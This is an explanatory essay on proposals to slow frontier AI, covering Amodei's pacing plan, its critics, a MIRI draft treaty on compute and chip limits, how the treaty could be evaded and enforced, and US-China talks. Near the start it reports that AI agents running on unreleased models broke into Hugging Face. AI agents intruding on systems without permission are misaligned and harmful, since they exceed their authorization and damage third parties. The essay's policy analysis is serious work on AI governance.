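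Delaying releases does much less to address loss of control. ChinaTalk acknowledges that it isn't pacing, because capabilities grow as fast as before. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on unreleased OpenAI models, so a longer wait before release wouldn't have prevented the attack. Delays could also speed up the race inside the companies if they used the time to develop the next generation with their best models. Fist and Khan add that a growing gap between public and internal models could give a single company great power over everyone else, for instance in cyber operations.

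So the scenario that protects the lead best adds the least time for alignment. ChinaTalk suggests that a company could both slow its research and hold back its models, so that Chinese companies would have less to copy while American ones did safety work. The waiting period Amodei wants doesn't do both, because it restricts how a company uses a new model in its own research but leaves it free to sell the model.

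### The objections

President Trump opposes any slowdown. Kumari reports his view that "whoever wins AI wins", and according to Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’*, he called the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy". His administration has been more receptive to outside checks. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed in September, recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators.

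David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objects to what people would lose from a slowdown. ChinaTalk's podcast discusses his reply to Amodei, including the cancer cures that an eighteen-month pause would delay. Such delays do harm people, and Carlsmith's estimate of that harm is one reason to keep a slowdown short. But Amodei isn't proposing an eighteen-month pause, and he wants companies to keep selling their existing models. Fist and Khan argue that limits on automated AI research needn't slow innovation overall, because companies could move people and chips to spreading the use of AI in other fields, or to safety work that would let research speed up again later.

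Astral Codex Ten argued in 2025 that safety rules affect the race with China so little that nobody can be sure whether they help or hurt. The essay predates the proposals for pacing, and a 90-day wait is a heavier burden than the rules it considered. Its account of Chinese strategy is more relevant. It argues that China accepts being a year or two behind in models and hopes to win by using AI more widely in factories, robots and weapons. If so, China's leaders aren't racing towards superintelligence, and an American slowdown is less likely to give them a dangerous lead in it. They might change their minds if the United States began treating superintelligence as the goal of the race.

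Some critics doubt that a short lead is as important as Amodei believes. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it has to lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, when factories, energy and alliances matter too. And he sees a contradiction in warning that people may lose control of AI while assuming that the United States would control whatever it built first.

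In a 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads can shape the rules that govern it. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, disputes the paper's assumptions that only a couple of years remain and that armies could use new abilities almost immediately. If armies need years to adopt a new model, falling a few months behind is less dangerous, so a longer slowdown carries less risk. But a critic who thinks AGI is far away has less reason to want a slowdown.

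In response to the plan, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, claimed that Amodei wanted to curb China's AI with technological barriers, preserve American dominance and shut China out of global governance. The first part is hard to deny, since Amodei openly wants to keep chips from China to lengthen the American lead. In November he called for coordination with Beijing on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Each export control makes the second step of his plan easier, but also gives Beijing another reason to distrust the third.

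In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. He points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and was about to go public. A rule that slows everyone equally does tend to keep the leader ahead, which is a reason for legislators to write the limits and for evaluators to answer to someone other than the companies. Amodei's November proposal for a law would partly achieve this.

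Other critics think the plan is too weak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but doubts that a slowdown by the democracies alone could make the risk "very small", as Amodei hopes. He thinks that making the risk so small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He doesn't believe researchers are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the research.

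Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei would nearly reverse this order, slowing down at home first and then seeking what agreement he can with China. Pausing during the talks, as Lifland proposes, would use up the lead his fallback depends on. If the United States paused for four months and the talks then collapsed, it might have only two or three months of its lead left.

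## A draft treaty for a worldwide halt

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and then negotiate an international slowdown. MIRI has drafted a much stricter agreement, under which the whole world would stop moving towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. MIRI put an early version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in response to people, including members of Congress, who had asked what legislation would help. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the full text, fifteen articles with a commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They don't expect governments to adopt it soon, and they call its numbers best guesses. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide limit on training compute,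 using principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

### Limits on training, chips and research

The main limit is on training compute, which the treaty counts in floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that chips perform.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer reports its code and data in advance, uses only approved methods, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
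| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model that already exists | Banned |

DeepSeek's R1, the model that alarmed investors in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They set the limit a little below the training compute of the strong models of 2025 to leave a margin for better algorithms. People could keep using existing models. Many of these have published weights that nobody can recall, so the treaty would only limit how much more they can be trained.

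Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and put it in a facility that inspectors can visit. Owners would keep their chips and could still run permitted models on them. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

If the treaty limited only compute, developers could still build better models by getting more out of each operation. The treaty therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research on better AI chips. Work on specific uses, such as drug discovery, stays legal. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their main precedent is a 1946 American law that makes information about designing nuclear weapons secret from the moment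 anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. Whether that law is constitutional remains unsettled.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which other states could join later. A technical body would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

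Some of the council's powers weaken the treaty. Inspectors can enter a suspected secret site within 24 hours, but only if the whole council agrees, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its intelligence services. Either country could also hold up every medium-sized training run in the other, because inspectors from both countries must approve each one.

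### Why inspectors can find chips

Inspectors would start with the factories. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on those processors, and two or three companies make most of the memory the chips need. Inspectors could follow new chips from these companies to their buyers, and sales records would help them trace chips already in use. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but allows nuclear inspections under a separate arrangement, which could serve as a model.

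Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with about 10,000 H100 chips, since large ones are hard to hide. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and think it would be hard below 100. Their proposed limit is only 16, so governments would need reporting laws, company records and whistleblowers to enforce it. The treaty would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum.

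Inspectors also have to know what the chips in a declared facility are doing. Training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does, so slow cables between them would let the owner run models but make large-scale training impractical. Inspectors could measure power use, or rerun some of the declared work and compare the results. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Devices built into the chips might do this checking remotely, but Scher and colleagues expect secure ones to take two to five years to develop.

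### What could get past the inspectors

Sixteen H100 chips need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. If training a dangerous model took 10²⁷ operations with today's methods, sixteen chips would need 2,000 years. An undeclared cluster of that size is therefore a poor way to break the ban at first.

But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. After five years at that rate, the 16 chips would need about eight years, and after ten years they would need 12 days. If the compute needed fell 16-fold a year, the lower of MIRI's two estimates of catch-up progress, then after three years they would need six months. These figures ignore the limited memory of so few chips, and a halt would slow algorithm research, so the real times should be longer. Progress can also come in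 jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold in one step.

Someone could also train one model on many small clusters in different buildings, each below the limit. The treaty bans research that would make this easier and forbids owners from splitting up their chips to avoid inspection.

Research that needs little compute is harder to police. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to building frontier models. Governments could interview these people, track their jobs and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and if a few of them worked on a different approach to AI, they might need only ordinary computers.

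Carlsmith worries that governments would keep racing on algorithms even if they stopped racing on compute. Each might prefer that nobody do secret research, but do it anyway because it assumes the others are. Cooperation in this stag hunt would then depend on the part of AI development that is hardest to inspect.

AI systems that do research are a newer problem for the treaty. Scher and colleagues' draft would let companies run existing models, partly because the models of August 2025 didn't seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. A year later, METR attributed around 80% of a large speed-up at Anthropic to the company's own use of AI. A treaty signed now would therefore have to stop companies from using permitted models for forbidden research. Inspectors would have to find out what a model was working on, which is more intrusive than checking whether a chip is training one. Scher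 and colleagues warned that such checks would become harder, or even impossible, the longer governments waited.

### Who has to join

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too, they think the next developer would need a couple of years. These estimates are for reaching the level at which the others stopped, so outsiders might take longer to build anything catastrophic.

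The table gives the same kind of estimate for outsiders of different sizes. It assumes members make no progress and the outsider gets no new chips, so the outsider can catch up only through better algorithms. One column uses the rate from Carlsmith's calculation and the other uses MIRI's 16-fold yearly fall.

| Outsider's compute | Time to catch up if the compute needed halves every 8 months | Time to catch up if it halves every 3 months |
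|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the leader's | 27 months | 10 months |
| A hundredth | 4.4 years | 20 months |
| A thousandth | 6.6 years | 30 months |

A one-year halt could exempt most of the world. At the slower rate of algorithmic progress, it would have to cover only projects with more than about a third of the leader's compute, and at the faster rate, those with more than a sixteenth. A five-year halt would have to cover projects with as little as 1/180 of the leader's compute at the slower rate, and about a millionth at the faster one. If the leader had 100,000 chips, a millionth would be a tenth of a chip. A long halt therefore depends on slowing algorithmic research. Otherwise, it would eventually have to cover home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

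A country outside the treaty is harmless if nobody in it can get enough chips for dangerous training. The treaty therefore requires members to deny AI chips and chipmaking machines to non-members, which also gives countries a reason to join. This works while dangerous training needs thousands of chips from a few suppliers. As training comes to need fewer chips, the ones outsiders already own will be enough, and the coalition will need either their governments' cooperation or force.

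### Destroying chips

Greenblatt thinks the deals that would help most are harder to enforce than the easiest arms control treaties but still possible. His cruder option, in which the United States and China each destroy a large share of their compute, would be much simpler to enforce.

At the Institute for Progress's rate of 3.25 months per halving of compute, destroying 90% would set each country back about 11 months. If China hid 1.5% of its chips, the share the AI Futures Project thinks inspectors might miss, it would keep a little over 11% of its original compute instead of 10%, a gain of less than three weeks. Under a complete ban, however, a project using the same hidden chips could be the only one still advancing.

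The two governments would still have to agree on how many chips each had to begin with. To keep the same relative advantage, the United States would have to destroy about 16 times as much computing power as China. The delay would happen only once, because factories would keep making chips unless the agreement also limited production. Scher and colleagues considered eliminating chips altogether. They think if governments dismantled the factories too, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. They chose inspection because it lets people keep the benefits of existing AI.

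### Force, withdrawal and the end of the halt

Members would first impose sanctions and visa bans on a country that kept trying to build superintelligence. As a last resort, the treaty authorises cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. An attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and couldn't use the attack to take territory or change a government. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

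These precedents involve a country without nuclear weapons. Members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, but a country outside the treaty would not have made that promise. The United States and China probably could not bomb each other's data centres without risking nuclear war, so the threat would work mainly against weaker countries. Carlsmith also warns that the more a coalition relies on force, the more likely it is to cause a war between great powers. But he thinks some threat may be necessary in case a member expels the inspectors, and suggests that countries could deliberately build approved data centres where others could destroy them.

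Any member could leave with twelve months' notice, but would have to give up its large clusters and chipmaking machines first. A country that left in order to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to keep them. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger safeguards that they left out of the treaty text, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

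The treaty has no end date. In their commentary, though not in the articles themselves, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years, experts agreed that the methods would work on superintelligence, and a worldwide monitored project was ready to proceed carefully. Members would review the treaty every three years, but the council could amend it only unanimously. The United States or China could therefore prolong the halt after the other thought it safe to resume, leaving the other no remedy except to withdraw.

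Carlsmith thinks standards for resuming can be too high. If governments demanded something like a formal proof of safety, the halt might continue even after the remaining risk from AI was smaller than the other dangers people face while they wait.

### The case for brakes

Carlsmith supports "building the brakes", or giving governments and companies the ability to stop if the evidence becomes worse. People can support this without believing that a halt is necessary now. Chip tracking, for example, takes a long time to set up and would be useful only if it existed before an emergency. He thinks political will could change greatly as AI begins to affect more people's lives, and that AI systems could help design better ways to monitor chips. To show what countries can do when they feel threatened, he uses Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised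 60 to 80 million people and spent about six trillion of today's dollars.

His greatest worry is concentrated power. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether planes are safe but doesn't build any, and many companies can compete under its rules. Rival countries have no such neutral regulator, so they may merge their work into one project or let the strongest state decide. That project or state would then control both the technology and the rules.

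Scher and colleagues reply that racing is worse, because between one and ten people might control the first aligned superintelligence. But they also think developers are unlikely to align a superintelligence under present conditions, so they don't mainly expect a race to end this way. Their argument is more persuasive to people who are optimistic about alignment. Those people have less reason to want a halt, but they should fear concentrated power whether the race or the treaty causes it.

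Carlsmith also thinks safety advocates have been too reluctant to admit that a halt could help authoritarian states. Scher and colleagues do admit that their treaty would give up the American lead. The limit of 10²⁴ operations is the same for a company with a million chips as for one with a few thousand, so the American advantage in compute would stop producing better models. Chinese companies would also have time to catch up by legal means. If the treaty then collapsed, the race could resume with neither country having much of a lead to use for safety.

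AI could also advance suddenly when the halt ended. During a halt, companies could build more chips to run existing models, while secret or permitted research continued to produce ideas that nobody could test at full scale. The first large training run afterwards might combine years of progress at once, before society had adapted to any of it. Unlike a halt that limited only the size of training runs, the draft treaty would reduce this danger by restricting research and letting the council limit chip production.

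A halt could also block safety research. Under the draft treaty, researchers could study existing models, and the technical body could exempt safety tests. But developers couldn't normally train more advanced models to see whether a safety method still worked on them. Anyone who invented a better way to train a model to be honest would need the technical body's approval before using it in a run above 10²² operations.

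How much this matters depends on how the time gained from a halt would be used. Scher and colleagues doubt that AI systems can safely do most of the alignment research, because early systems may be too weak or misaligned, and stronger ones would be more dangerous. Carlsmith wants the time mainly for that research, and would let developers proceed in stages as they meet each safety standard. He also rejects the idea that people worried about AI should abandon alignment research and work only for a ban. The treaty is consistent with the belief that today's methods can't work, but it would waste much of the time gained if they can.

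### What governments have agreed

After China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced regular talks about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements. They are almost identical, except that China calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and the White House calls them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which avoids the term "artificial intelligence" that Donald Trump dislikes.

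Neither announcement mentions slowing down. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the governments hadn't set a date for opening the channel or settled what information they would share. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026) reports that before the summit, Trump opposed new rules that might slow AI, though he said the authorities could step in if necessary. China stressed human control of advanced systems.

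US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States had "begun that important work". Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and the remarks it reports contain no limits on training or chips.

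Still, these steps resemble part of the early stages of MIRI's plan. Scher and colleagues describe a gradual path to the treaty that begins with joint declarations and information sharing. Secure channels between American and Chinese officials come next, along with yearly confidential reports on the most dangerous systems and advance notice of large training runs. Only then would the two countries test ways of checking chips and negotiate limits. The dialogue so far is also well short of Amodei's third step, which begins with bans on certain dangerous uses.

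Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought a system for reporting incidents was possible but didn't expect comprehensive rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks governments might use it when an AI agent gets into computers in the other country without permission. He points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Kyle Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

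Chris McGuire, who used to work on the US National Security Council, thinks the summit's modest results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes restraint harder to agree on. A longer American lead might help with that. But Trump doesn't want to share the lead, and a Chinese government that was further behind would have more reason to suspect a freeze was meant to keep it there.

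McGuire does think the talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence in the other. Under MIRI's plan, the two would have to go further and let each other's inspectors into their data centres. The AI Futures Project gives a 5 to 20% chance to anything like its own slowdown agreement, which is less strict than MIRI's treaty. Scher and colleagues give no probability for theirs, but they believe leaders would be willing to act if they understood the danger.
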